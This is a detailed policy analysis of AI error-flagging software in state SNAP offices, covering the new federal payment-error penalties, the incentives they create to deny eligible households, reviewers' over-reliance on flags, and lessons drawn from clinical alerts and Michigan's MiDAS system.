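The strongest alternative to effort as an explanation is whether caseworkers already had their own view of the client. Swiss caseworkers met their clients about once a month and had chosen programmes for years without the software, so they had their own opinions to weigh against its advice. Polish caseworkers had to assign a profile straight after registration, when they might barely know the person, and the profiles had not existed before the scheme. Many may have had no view about which profile was right. This difference would produce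 the same results as a difference in effort, and it is consistent with the clinical experiments, in which people kept answers they had good grounds for.

The effect of authority is equally hard to separate from that of effort. The Swiss tool was a temporary pilot that caseworkers were free to ignore, while the Polish one was part of a national system with a legal basis. Writing a justification takes time and also puts a caseworker's name to a decision that a manager might question, which worried some staff in Allegheny.

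In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) combined different kinds of evidence on the Polish scheme and found that policy, office organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how caseworkers oversaw the algorithm. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot show how caseworkers would have behaved if the ministry had changed only the rule about justifications.

An agency could isolate the effect of effort by giving two randomly chosen groups of staff the same tool and requiring only one group to justify overrides. The test would need to include cases in which the researchers already knew the right answer. Otherwise they could not interpret a rise in compliance, because the requirement discourages staff from rejecting bad advice as well as good.

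## AI error flags in state food-assistance offices

Polish caseworkers had a personal reason to accept the computer's advice, because they had to write a justification if they rejected it. In American food-assistance offices, the pressure to act on AI advice comes from the state budget. A new federal penalty for mistakes in SNAP payments could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and several have bought software that flags possible mistakes before the money goes out.

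### The penalty

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. The tax and spending law of 2025, known as H.R. 1, makes a state pay part of that cost if its payment error rate is 6% or more. Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) gives the scale:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
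| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

Officials calculate the rate by adding overpaid dollars to underpaid dollars and dividing the sum by all the benefits the state issued, so the two kinds of mistake do not cancel out. The figures come from a random sample of cases that state auditors reinvestigate. In fiscal 2024 the auditors disregarded differences of $56 or less.

USDA (2026), the federal department that runs SNAP, put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%. Grocery Dive reported that all but ten states were over 6%. Most of these errors are honest mistakes. State of Michigan (2025) cites workers using the wrong pay stub or miscalculating a household's expenses, and clients forgetting to report a change in income.

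Because the scale has steps, a small change in the error rate can be expensive. Michigan's rate was 9.89% in fiscal 2025, and Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* estimates the possible cost to the state at $300 million a year. If the rate had been 0.11 percentage points higher, Michigan's share would have been 15% instead of 10%, or about $450 million. Under the law, states with a rate of 13.33% or more get an extra year or two before they have to pay, so a state at 13% could start paying before one at 14%.

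As of 7 December 2026, cost-sharing was still due to start on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028, but Congress may soon change that date. On 6 December, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill that would postpone cost-sharing to fiscal 2030 (Times Republican, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, 2026). The conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it (Henderson, *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*, 2026).

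A delay would change the case for buying error-flagging software less than one might expect, because the penalty lags behind the mistakes. The share for fiscal 2028 depends on a state's rate in fiscal 2025 or 2026, whichever is lower, and the share for each later year depends on the rate three years earlier. Fiscal 2026 ended in September. Under current law, then, an error that a state prevents in December 2026 can first reduce its bill in fiscal 2030, the same year in which cost-sharing would begin under the deal. (The final bill could change which years count.)

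### What the rate leaves out

The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. If a state wrongly denies an applicant or cuts off someone who still qualifies, it makes no payment, so there is no payment error. Federal officials track these cases separately, using a measure known as CAPER. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that the measure covers denials, terminations and suspensions. CAPER does not affect how much of the benefit bill a state must pay.

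A small example shows the incentive this creates. Suppose an office has 100 households that should each get $200 a month. It pays 90 correctly and underpays the other ten by $100 each. The office has issued $19,000 with $1,000 in errors, a rate of 5.3%. If it had wrongly denied those ten households instead, they would have lost twice as much, but the office would have issued $18,000 with no payment errors, for a rate of zero.

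CAPER is also hard to interpret. In fiscal 2024 it was 49.83% in Michigan and 54.99% in Florida, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a table of state results. The measure includes procedural faults in decisions that were otherwise right, so Michigan's figure does not mean that half of the households denied benefits there were eligible. The budget penalty would also give a state no reason to notice if wrongful denials were rising.

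A worker can often clear a flag in more than one way. If software flags a possible second job, the worker can check the file and find that the job ended in March, or ask the applicant for proof and deny the case if none arrives in time. Either way, the risk of a payment error is gone. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), Phil Mayer, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, a civil rights group, pointed to the incentive to deny benefits wrongly when he raised concerns about AI in benefits decisions.

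### What four states are doing

Michigan has the best-documented tool. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for building AI systems, and helps staff review a case line by line before the state issues benefits. A separate program reads documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures, which a person can verify.

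Rebecca Plevin investigated the spread of AI error-flagging tools for the news site Proof News in November 2026. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), which introduces an interview with Plevin, describes the systems as untested. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* summarises the investigation. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to find errors or inconsistencies before a worker approves a case. A department spokesperson told Proof News that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision".

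That assurance doesn't specify what the specialist must do with a flag. None of these accounts explains whether staff can approve a case while a flag is open, or whether they must give a reason for dismissing one. The Polish and Allegheny cases suggest that these rules could considerably affect how often staff dismiss flags.

Nevada spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that analyses the state's whole SNAP caseload and gives each potential error a risk score. Workers can then start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects to have it fully working by early 2027.

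Florida's plans are vaguer. Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor* reports a $4 million item in the state budget for a contractor that can use machine learning to review eligibility decisions. It is unclear from the five sentences of instructions whether the software would only flag cases for staff or also decide them, although federal rules reserve the decision for civil servants. The contractor is meant to help bring Florida's error rate, which was just over 15% in fiscal 2024, below 6%. Modernising the ageing computer system that processes applications might have prevented some errors, but legislators rejected a request for nearly $50 million to do so.

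### Dollars found, but no dismissal rates

None of these accounts gives the share of flags that staff accept or dismiss, and Blake reports that Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly. In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan requested records that might provide these figures. It wants to know, among other things, whether the tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or on those from people whose first language isn't English.

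The states and their suppliers have published dollar amounts instead. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told a state senate subcommittee in March that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public reports that in about 1,500 of these reviews it had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. (Blake's summary attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reviews, which would make the average less than $9 per review rather than about $100.)

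Even $100 per review is difficult to interpret. If Michigan's 10% share would cost $300 million, the state issues roughly $3 billion in benefits a year. It would have to eliminate about $117 million in errors to get its error rate just below 6%. If each review prevents one month's error of $100, that would take nearly 1.2 million reviews a year. If each error would have continued for a full year, about 100,000 reviews would be enough, and Michigan was already on course for 70,000. The published figure is therefore consistent with a tool that barely reduces the error rate and with one that brings it most of the way to that target. The figure also counts *potential* errors, some of which staff may have checked and found not to be errors.

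SAS reports that its software helped Nevada's caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. The figure comes from the seller and covers only overpayments, although underpayments count equally toward the error rate. Nevada's claim that the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays would be more convincing if someone had reinvestigated the flagged cases that ended in denial.

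States are unusually well placed to measure how accurate the flags are and how workers respond to them. Their auditors already reinvestigate a random sample of cases, interviewing the household again and collecting new information. For each audited case, a state could check whether the tool had raised a flag and how the worker had responded. That would show how many flags were correct, how many correct flags staff had dismissed, and how many errors the tool had missed. Hospitals have to pay experts to reread records to get comparable information. The error rates published so far cannot settle the question. APHSA (2026), an association of human-services agencies, points out that fiscal 2025 was almost over when H.R. 1 became law, so the results mostly reflect how states worked before it.

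### What happened when nobody checked the flags

Michigan has tried automated flags before, with bad results. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a fraud-detection system. Within two years the agency had used it to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud, and demanded repayments of roughly five times the benefits they had received. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Michigan Public reports that more than 1,000 people went bankrupt. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering 3,000 of those it had wrongly accused.

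MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data, however small, as fraud and gave the person ten days to respond. It also averaged people's income over time instead of using individual pay cheques. If someone earned $650 a week for eight weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next five, their average over the 13 weeks would be $400 a week. The software would then flag $400 of apparently hidden earnings in each of the five weeks when the person truthfully reported none.

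About 7% of those accusations were correct, almost exactly the same share as for the alerts in the Seoul emergency department, where doctors could dismiss the bad alerts and nearly always did. Michele Gilman, a law professor, told States Newsroom that people in Michigan could get a human to look at their case only by filing an appeal. An error rate that wastes doctors' time can do serious harm to people when nobody has the chance to dismiss a false flag first.

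Adding a reviewer would have helped, but the reviewer would have had to be very good at spotting false accusations. Out of 100 accusations, 93 were false. If staff had kept all seven true ones and dismissed half of the false ones, about 87% of the remaining accusations would still have been false. To cut that share to 10%, staff would have had to dismiss more than 99% of the false accusations. Gilman also warns that reviewers who don't know a system's limits may defer to it too much.

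The new SNAP tools differ from MiDAS in two ways. Staff are supposed to review each flag before anything happens to the household, and the tools check for payment errors, which are much more common than fraud. The second difference affects precision. Suppose a tool flags 90% of the cases that contain a problem and 5% of those that don't. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| Cases that contain the problem | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
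|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows, but it is precise only when the problem is common, which is why Gilman expects fraud detection to produce many false alarms. In practice, officials can confuse fraud with error. Knezek told legislators that the Michigan tool would let the department target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the state attributes payment errors mainly to unintentional mistakes.

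The same arithmetic implies that a tool will become less precise as an office makes fewer errors. If better training and document scanning reduced the share of cases with errors from 20% to 5%, about half of the flags would be false, even though the software had not changed. Staff who had learned to trust the flags would then follow more wrong ones or start dismissing flags in general.

### A simulation of how flags could pay off

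No state has published results that would show whether flags work, so the most detailed evidence is Chohlas-Wood's simulation. It uses audited SNAP cases from fiscal 2024 and covers the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that started with a simulated error rate of 6% or more. It compares three ways of deciding what an experienced reviewer should check before benefits go out.

With risk scores alone, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, based on features such as household size and income. The reviewer starts at the top and checks certain parts of each case, such as earned income or housing costs. Checking each part takes 10 minutes, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting any error there.

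With AI flags alone, the software detects 80% of the errors that are visible in the case file, and 80% of its flags are correct. Each flag takes five minutes to check, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors.

In the combined approach, reviewers check all the flags first, beginning with the riskiest cases. They then do ordinary checks on cases without flags.

Combining flags with risk scores brought 26 of the 27 jurisdictions below the 6% target, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. Flags alone often fell short because many errors are not visible in the file. In California, flags reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed, but in Massachusetts there were too few visible errors for flags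 to reach it.

Much of the sevenfold difference follows from the assumptions. One hundred flags take 500 minutes to check and lead to 64 corrections (80% of 80), or one every 7.8 minutes. One hundred ordinary checks take 1,000 minutes. Even if every check covered a part of the case with an error, only 50 would succeed, or one every 20 minutes. If only one check in five covered an error, each success would take 100 minutes.

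The simulation's assumption of 10 minutes per part may be too pessimistic. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case. The simulation counts those as two parts, which would take 20 minutes. The quick checks may have missed more errors, but if they did not, using risk scores would take far less caseworker time than the simulation suggests.

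Chohlas-Wood tested how much the results depend on such assumptions by changing them one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of the combination |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 |
| Checking a flag takes 2.5 minutes | 8.0 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 |
| An ordinary check takes 20 minutes per part | 14.0 |
| An ordinary check takes 5 minutes per part | 3.5 |
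| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time | 2.8 |
| Ordinary checks succeed 90% of the time | 2.5 |
| Risk scores identify every case with an error | 3.0 |

The combination stayed cheaper in every test, but its advantage shrank by more than half in several. The AI's ability to detect errors matters most when flags are used alone. Flags alone brought only 14 of the 27 jurisdictions below 6% if the software missed errors such as a worker's failure to verify information, but all 27 if it could somehow find unreported income.

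Other simplifications make all three approaches look better. The public data leave out ineligible households, so the simulated error rates start a few percentage points below the official ones and the 6% target is easier to reach. For risk scores and the combination, Chohlas-Wood also picked the best set of checks for each state with hindsight. The costs exclude building the software. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that it is still unclear whether AI can find SNAP errors reliably enough.

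### If reviewers dismiss good flags

The assumption that reviewers correct 80% of real errors deserves the most scrutiny, because in the experiments with doctors and caseworkers, accurate advice corrected only about 38% to 64% of the answers that were, or would have been, wrong. The lowest rate Chohlas-Wood tested was 60%, and at that rate the combination brought 24 jurisdictions below the target instead of 26.

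Reviewers of flags could well do better than those groups. They did not make the original decision, so they have no answer of their own to defend, and the flag comes with the information needed to check it. But correcting a mistake takes two steps, because the reviewer sends the case back to the caseworker who made it. In Michigan, the person who handles the flag may also decide the case, which is closer to the position of a doctor responding to an alert.

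Chohlas-Wood did not vary the flags' precision, so the next table extends the simulation's assumptions to a lower precision and a lower correction rate. The cost is based on Chohlas-Wood's figure of $30 an hour for the state's share of a reviewer's wages and benefits.

| Precision | Real errors that reviewers correct | Corrections per 100 flags | Minutes per correction | Cost to the state per correction |
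|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64 | 7.8 | $4 |
| 80% | 30% | 24 | 20.8 | $10 |
| 20% | 80% | 16 | 31 | $16 |
| 20% | 30% | 6 | 83 | $42 |

If reviewers corrected 56% of real errors, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did, 100 flags with 80% precision would lead to about 45 corrections, at 11 minutes each, and the tool would still be very useful.

The last row is more likely than it may seem, because people who see mostly worthless alerts tend to dismiss the good ones too. An agency that buys an imprecise tool should therefore not expect its reviewers to keep correcting 80% of the real errors. At 83 minutes per correction, flags would be barely better than ordinary checks that find an error one time in five, even with Chohlas-Wood's slow estimate of 10 minutes per check.

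Dismissing a correct flag is especially harmful in the combined approach because flagged cases get no further search, so any error the reviewer fails to correct remains. Unflagged cases can still get an ordinary check later. Chohlas-Wood found that the combined approach is therefore hurt more when reviewers fail to correct errors than when the software fails to flag them. Changing the order of work so that reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but it usually cost more.

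For the state, though, every row in the table is cheap. An error has to exceed $56 a month to count toward the rate, and the corrections in the last row cost $42. In all of Chohlas-Wood's scenarios, reviewing generally cost far less than the smallest penalty. A state could rationally buy a bad tool and keep using it, since the wasted hours would cost little compared with the penalty. The main limit is the number of experienced reviewers, who could be processing applications instead.

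### If reviewers follow false flags

A false flag in the simulation costs five minutes and does no other harm. Real reviewers will sometimes act on one and change a benefit that was right. In Los Angeles, wrong suggestions spoiled about 51% of the answers that caseworkers would otherwise have got right. If reviewers were equally easy to mislead, and corrected 56% of the real errors, the results for 100 flags would be:

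| Precision | Errors corrected | New errors created |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 | 10 |
| 48% | 27 | 27 |
| 20% | 11 | 41 |

Below a precision of about 48%, the tool would create more errors than it removed. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the Los Angeles caseworkers had to rely on memory, while a reviewer can compare the numbers with the pay stub, so many false flags should be easy to dismiss. False flags are harder to dismiss when the file does not settle the facts, such as whether an adult son who gets mail at the address also buys and eats food with the family.

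A reviewer's natural response to those flags is to ask for more documents. Chohlas-Wood warns that this could delay benefits and burden applicants, but did not include either effect in the simulation. An eligible household that sends the documents waits longer for its food assistance. If it misses the deadline and the worker denies the case, the payment error rate will not include the mistaken denial, and the state may count the flag as a success.

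## How a benefits office differs from a clinic

A caseworker who acts on a false flag may never find out it was false, whereas a doctor who wrongly cancels a drug is more likely to find out, because the patient may come back no better. Several such differences should affect how often staff follow advice, some making it more likely and others less.

### What the user knows, and what the rules settle

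A doctor renewing a prescription often knows the patient, but an eligibility worker may be dealing with a stranger. *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work* (Cook and East, 2023) studied new SNAP applicants in one unnamed state, who phone a statewide line for their interview. The next free caseworker takes the call, sees the case for the first time, and talks to the applicant for about 20 minutes. Workers who know so little about a household will probably follow more of the AI's advice about the facts than doctors would, whether it is right or wrong, because they have little to check it against.

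Eligibility workers apply SNAP rules every day, so they should score higher than the 49% that Los Angeles nonprofit staff scored on a test without help, though nobody has given eligibility workers the same test. Their knowledge of the rules should help them reject wrong advice about the rules, but it could also lead them to reject correct advice, especially just after a rule has changed.

The rules also leave fewer good reasons for an override. A doctor can agree that an alert is accurate and still prescribe the drug, because the benefit outweighs the risk. A caseworker who agrees that the rules don't allow a deduction cannot grant it because the family needs the money. In SNAP, then, an override is usually right only if the advice is wrong about a rule or a fact. For advice of the same accuracy, we should expect fewer appropriate overrides than in a hospital. Staff should follow more of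 the right advice for this reason, and less of the wrong advice if they have time to look up the rule. (Unemployment claims are closer to medicine, since an adjudicator has to judge whether someone had a good enough reason to quit.)

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* attributes some payment errors to eligibility systems that apply policy incorrectly or need awkward workarounds. A caseworker who deliberately enters a figure in an unusual place to get the right result from an old system could receive a false flag for it.

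### No discretion over the rules, but some influence on the result

In the state that Cook and East studied, caseworkers have no discretion over the eligibility rules. They enter what they learn about an applicant into software that determines whether the applicant qualifies. A team of editors checks about ten cases a month for each experienced caseworker. Anyone whose accuracy falls below 90% faces coaching, a written warning or further discipline. A doctor at the Boston hospital, by contrast, could override an allergy alert by typing "OK".

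If the 90% threshold applies to each month's ten cases, a caseworker is allowed only one error among them. Someone who gets 90% of cases right over the long run would still exceed that limit by chance in about one month out of four. People monitored this closely have a reason to follow the tool's advice whether it is right or wrong, because a mistake that the tool also made is easier to defend. Some child-protection staff in Allegheny County described similar pressure.

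An applicant's chance of being approved for SNAP depended slightly on which caseworker answered the phone. Cook and East analysed 88,543 decisions on applications from 2012 to 2016. Calls went to whichever caseworker was free, so applicants who applied at the same time and needed the same kind of caseworker were in effect randomly assigned. A caseworker one standard deviation more inclined to approve raised the chance of approval by one percentage point, from an average of 52%. This affected whether people ever received SNAP, not just when they received it.

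Caseworkers seem to influence approvals mainly through how they guide people through the application process. Incomplete applications accounted for 77% of denials. When the caseworker was one standard deviation more inclined to approve, the share of applications left incomplete was about one percentage point lower, roughly as large as the whole effect on approvals. Cook and East cannot tell whether this is because some caseworkers were unusually helpful or because others were unusually discouraging.

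An override rate would not capture how caseworkers follow up on flags they accept. Suppose two caseworkers both accept a flag about a missing pay stub. One explains on the phone which stub the applicant needs and how to send it, while the other sends a standard letter. The log would show the same response for both, but the first caseworker's applicant is more likely to get benefits.

AI advice could help by listing everything missing from the application while the applicant is still on the line. It could also do harm by taking up time the caseworker would have spent helping the applicant. Cook and East cite a state that automated application help caseworkers used to provide, and fewer people received benefits. Waiting times and backlogs also grew, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from losing the caseworkers' help.

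### Turnover and caseload

FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, blames staffing problems at SNAP agencies largely on chronic underfunding and turnover. New staff have less experience to help them judge a tool's advice. In the study of child-abuse hotline screening, less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely. High turnover should therefore make caseworkers more likely to follow a tool's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Training could offset some of this, but only if new staff learn to decide cases without the tool.

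A heavy caseload probably leads staff to choose whatever takes less work, as the Swiss and Polish job centres suggest. Route Fifty's *AI improvements to Medicaid must account for needs of eligibility workers* reports that staff who decide cases for Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme, often enter the same data by hand in several disconnected systems. Many also suffer from what an expert at Code for America calls "information overload". These staff would probably accept a figure the software has already filled in, and close a flag that requires searching another system. Many doctors are rushed too, so caseload may be a smaller difference between the two settings than the others.

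### Errors that staff never hear about

If a doctor wrongly overrides an alert, an allergic reaction can appear within minutes, while kidney damage may take much longer to notice. The doctor may have gone home by then, but the patient is usually still in somebody's care.

In SNAP, an audit or a benefits renewal may reveal an overpayment. Most households in Cook and East's state had to renew every six months. Federal rules also require reviews of a sample of denials, but a wrongful denial outside that sample is usually discovered only if the applicant appeals, applies again or complains. Among applicants whose approval depended on which caseworker they got, few applied again. Those who did would probably have reached a different caseworker on the statewide line, so the first caseworker would have learned nothing from the new application.

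Many eligible people may miss out on benefits this way. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* summarises a newer study by Cook, East and Elizabeth Cox, which covers about a decade of one state's records. The state denied 35% of new applications and 32% of renewals for procedural reasons, meaning the applicant had not completed the process. Some of these households would not have qualified anyway, but procedural denials at renewal were just as common among people with no earnings, who were very likely still eligible.

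Missing feedback can also mislead staff about the tool's accuracy. Suppose the tool raises 100 false flags, and the caseworker asks each household for proof. Seventy households send documents showing that the flag was wrong. The other 30 don't reply and lose their benefits. A caseworker who treats silence as confirmation would wrongly conclude that 30% of the flags were right.

If caseworkers get less feedback than hospital doctors, and some of it is misleading, they should be slower to learn to dismiss bad advice. They would follow wrong flags for longer, but they might also be slower to start dismissing correct ones. Caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, but they had only 45 questions and nobody told them the correct answers.

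Caseworkers are also less likely than doctors to see the results of their mistakes, because doctors are more likely to meet the patient again. A wrongful denial costs a household its food money, and an overpayment costs the government money that the household may later have to repay. A caseworker who sees neither result has one less reason to check the AI's advice.

### Do penalties favour flags that ask for proof?

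The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, so the new federal penalties treat two kinds of wrong advice very differently.

| Advice | Result if right and followed | Result if wrong and followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more proof | May prevent a payment error | May delay or deny an eligible household's benefits, with no payment error |
| Approve the case | Eligible household gets benefits | Overpayment, which counts if auditors sample the case |

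Staff who cared only about payment errors would therefore over-rely on the AI by accepting every recommendation to ask for proof, and under-rely on it by distrusting every suggestion to approve a case.

Some evidence fits this argument. According to Times Republican, Ty Jones Cox of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warned in December 2026 that states will probably take SNAP away from more eligible families unless Congress delays the penalties. In the records that Cook, Cox and East studied, the overall denial rate was 65% when work requirements were in effect and 60% when they were waived, and procedural denials accounted for the whole difference. This shows that extra paperwork can exclude applicants, but not that caseworkers prefer to demand it.

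The penalty also falls on the state's budget, not on the caseworker, so it affects individual decisions only if managers pass the pressure on, for example through case reviews. Managers' attitudes seem to matter. In a national survey from 2000, cited by Cook and East, applicants were more likely to complete the process at offices whose supervisors were keener to enrol people. About 80% of supervisors held such views. Cook and East describe caseworkers as wanting both to help people who qualify and to avoid errors. But these findings predate the new penalties, and the state Cook and East studied was not being fined.

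The incentive is weaker when the caseworker is deciding how much to pay. Underpayments count toward the error rate, so a caseworker who follows a false flag and cuts a correct benefit creates a payment error. The difference between the two kinds of advice is greatest when the caseworker is deciding whether to pay a household at all.

A caseworker trying to save effort could either approve a case or ask for proof. Approving a case finishes it, while asking for proof means contacting the household and reading what it sends. But in the state Cook and East studied, the system automatically denies an application if information is still missing after 30 days, so a request for proof can end a case with no further work.

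The penalties probably make staff more willing to accept flags that call for proof, but nobody has measured by how much. The closest evidence is from child protection in Douglas County, where a risk score changed only two decisions, both toward further action. The pressure could grow. *The 2026 Farm Bill* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the bill the Senate agriculture committee approved in September would raise the highest state share of benefit costs from 15% to 20% starting in fiscal 2031.

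### Who may decide a SNAP case

Federal law requires merit staff, the civil servants who also decide unemployment claims, to decide who qualifies for SNAP and for how much. Their work includes interviewing applicants and calculating benefits. An AI tool can advise them but cannot replace them. The law does not determine how carefully they check its advice.

The requirement still stood in November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the House farm bill and the Senate committee's version would both let states hire contractors to decide cases in certain circumstances. FRAC reports that the House bill would bar explicit incentives for contractors to delay or deny benefits. It would also specify that using contractors is not a "major change" in a state's operations, which would exempt the switch from some federal review. FRAC opposes the bill and argues that earlier privatisation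 led to more errors and delays.

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) is also reconsidering the rule. In March 2025 the federal personnel office advised that states may choose how to staff such programmes unless another law requires a particular method. According to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo from May, the department is reviewing how this advice fits with SNAP's own staffing law. In the meantime, the department is inviting states to propose trials in which other staff decide cases.

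The memo also reminds states that contractors are already allowed to screen applications, help people apply and gather the required proof. A contractor who follows a false AI flag and asks for a document could therefore cause the household to lose its benefits, even though a public employee still makes the formal decision.

It is unclear whether contractors would follow advice more often than civil servants. A short-term contractor might know less about the programme and defer to the tool more. The contract's terms would probably matter too, since a company paid per finished case would have a reason to accept whatever closes cases fastest.

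### The 2024 framework on AI in nutrition benefits

USDA (2024) published a framework for states that use AI in its nutrition programmes. It recommends that AI never deny, reduce or end benefits by itself. A trained person with the authority to override the tool should check each recommendation to do so, rather than just watch a batch of decisions go through, and should be accountable for the decision.

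The framework is unusually specific about over-reliance. Agencies should give reviewers a suitable workload and regularly observe them in real conditions. If staff accept advice without proper scrutiny, the agency should stop using the tool until it has redesigned the work and retrained them. Staff who use AI to calculate benefits should also know how to do the calculation without it. When an agency denies benefits, it must explain why, even if the denial is procedural.

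These safeguards would partly counteract the payment penalties because they require the most scrutiny for decisions that harm applicants. But the framework does not specify how many cases a reviewer can handle or how much scrutiny is enough. It also suggests looking for patterns in the AI-informed decisions that people successfully appeal, which misses people who never appeal.

The framework's authority is now doubtful. USDA wrote it in response to an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and took its risk categories from a White House memorandum that the administration replaced that April. Neither change automatically cancelled the framework, but much of it was only a recommendation to begin with. The staffing rule and the right to appeal come from other laws and do not depend on the framework.

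Separate guidance from January 2024 covered automation in SNAP. APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024) reports that the guidance required states to get federal approval for any use of AI, through a waiver or a trial called a demonstration project. States had to describe how the technology would affect access to the programme and merit staff's work, and how they would monitor it. This process would let officials ask about overrides before a tool goes live.

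### Independent review in a clinic and in a benefits office

Medicine has a legal test for whether a professional can check software's advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

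The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It expects developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its advice and how well it has performed. The software should also indicate when important patient information is missing. Software that advises on urgent decisions generally does not qualify for the exemption, because the clinician has too little time to review the advice. The FDA also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to regulate such software as a device if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

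This test does not apply to benefits software, but it is a useful standard. SNAP advice is often a single answer because the rules allow only one, so what matters is whether the caseworker can check it. The test's weakness is that it covers whether people can check the advice, not whether they do. The medical students in Lyell's experiment could open a drug reference from every alert, yet they followed nearly two thirds of the false ones.

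A caseworker would need to see the rule, the facts the tool used, the document each fact came from, and any missing facts to review advice independently. Some advice would then be quick to check. If the tool flags that the caseworker entered $650 for rent but the lease shows $850, the caseworker can open the lease, make sure it is current and correct the figure. Jennifer Thom of Code for America told Route Fifty about a similar arrangement, in which software fills in a form and the worker can check the source of any field.

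Other advice, such as a flag about who belongs to the household, may be impossible to check from the file. A clear explanation of why the tool raised the flag would not supply the missing fact.

Time is the other constraint. At 20 minutes per interview, a caseworker could complete 21 interviews in seven hours. If each case produced two flags that took five minutes each to check, as assumed in Chohlas-Wood's simulation, an interview would take 30 minutes and the caseworker could complete only 14. An office that still expected 21 would leave no time for the checks. By the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions, advice that staff have no time to review should not count as independently reviewable, however well the software explains it.

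Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that reviewers need time and support to overturn AI decisions. They note that existing research does not establish which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices, and that agencies often buy AI to handle more cases with less effort. An agency that needs the time savings to justify the purchase will find it hard to give that time back to reviewers.

### What carries over from the clinic

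Some findings about clinical alerts depend on how people handle advice they cannot easily check, and these should hold in a benefits office. Others depend on the poor quality of hospital alerts or on what doctors know about their patients, and these are much less likely to hold there.

| Form of advice | Clinical finding | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Wrong advice makes people abandon right answers | Yes | Los Angeles caseworkers were also misled when relying on memory |
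| Answers | Experience protects against wrong advice | Partly | Experienced staff know the rules better, but may know little about the household |
| Answers | Doctors override most drug alerts | No | Caseworkers ask for the answer, and have not had years of useless ones |
| Drafts | Checking and editing use up the time saved on writing | Probably | The Colorado trial found no significant time saving either |
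| Drafts | Clinicians leave most drafts unused | No | Colorado adjudicators asked for each draft and chose its topics |
| Flags | Many false alerts lead people to dismiss true ones | Probably, but more slowly | A household that fails to send proof can make a false flag look right |
| Flags | Making overrides harder increases compliance | Yes, for right and wrong flags | Closely monitored staff have even more reason to comply |
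| Flags | Most overrides of some alerts are appropriate | Only if the flags are imprecise | SNAP rules leave few good reasons to reject a correct flag |
| Flags | Doctors override 90% or more of some alerts | Not as a forecast | The rate depends on precision, effort and the user's own knowledge, which all differ |
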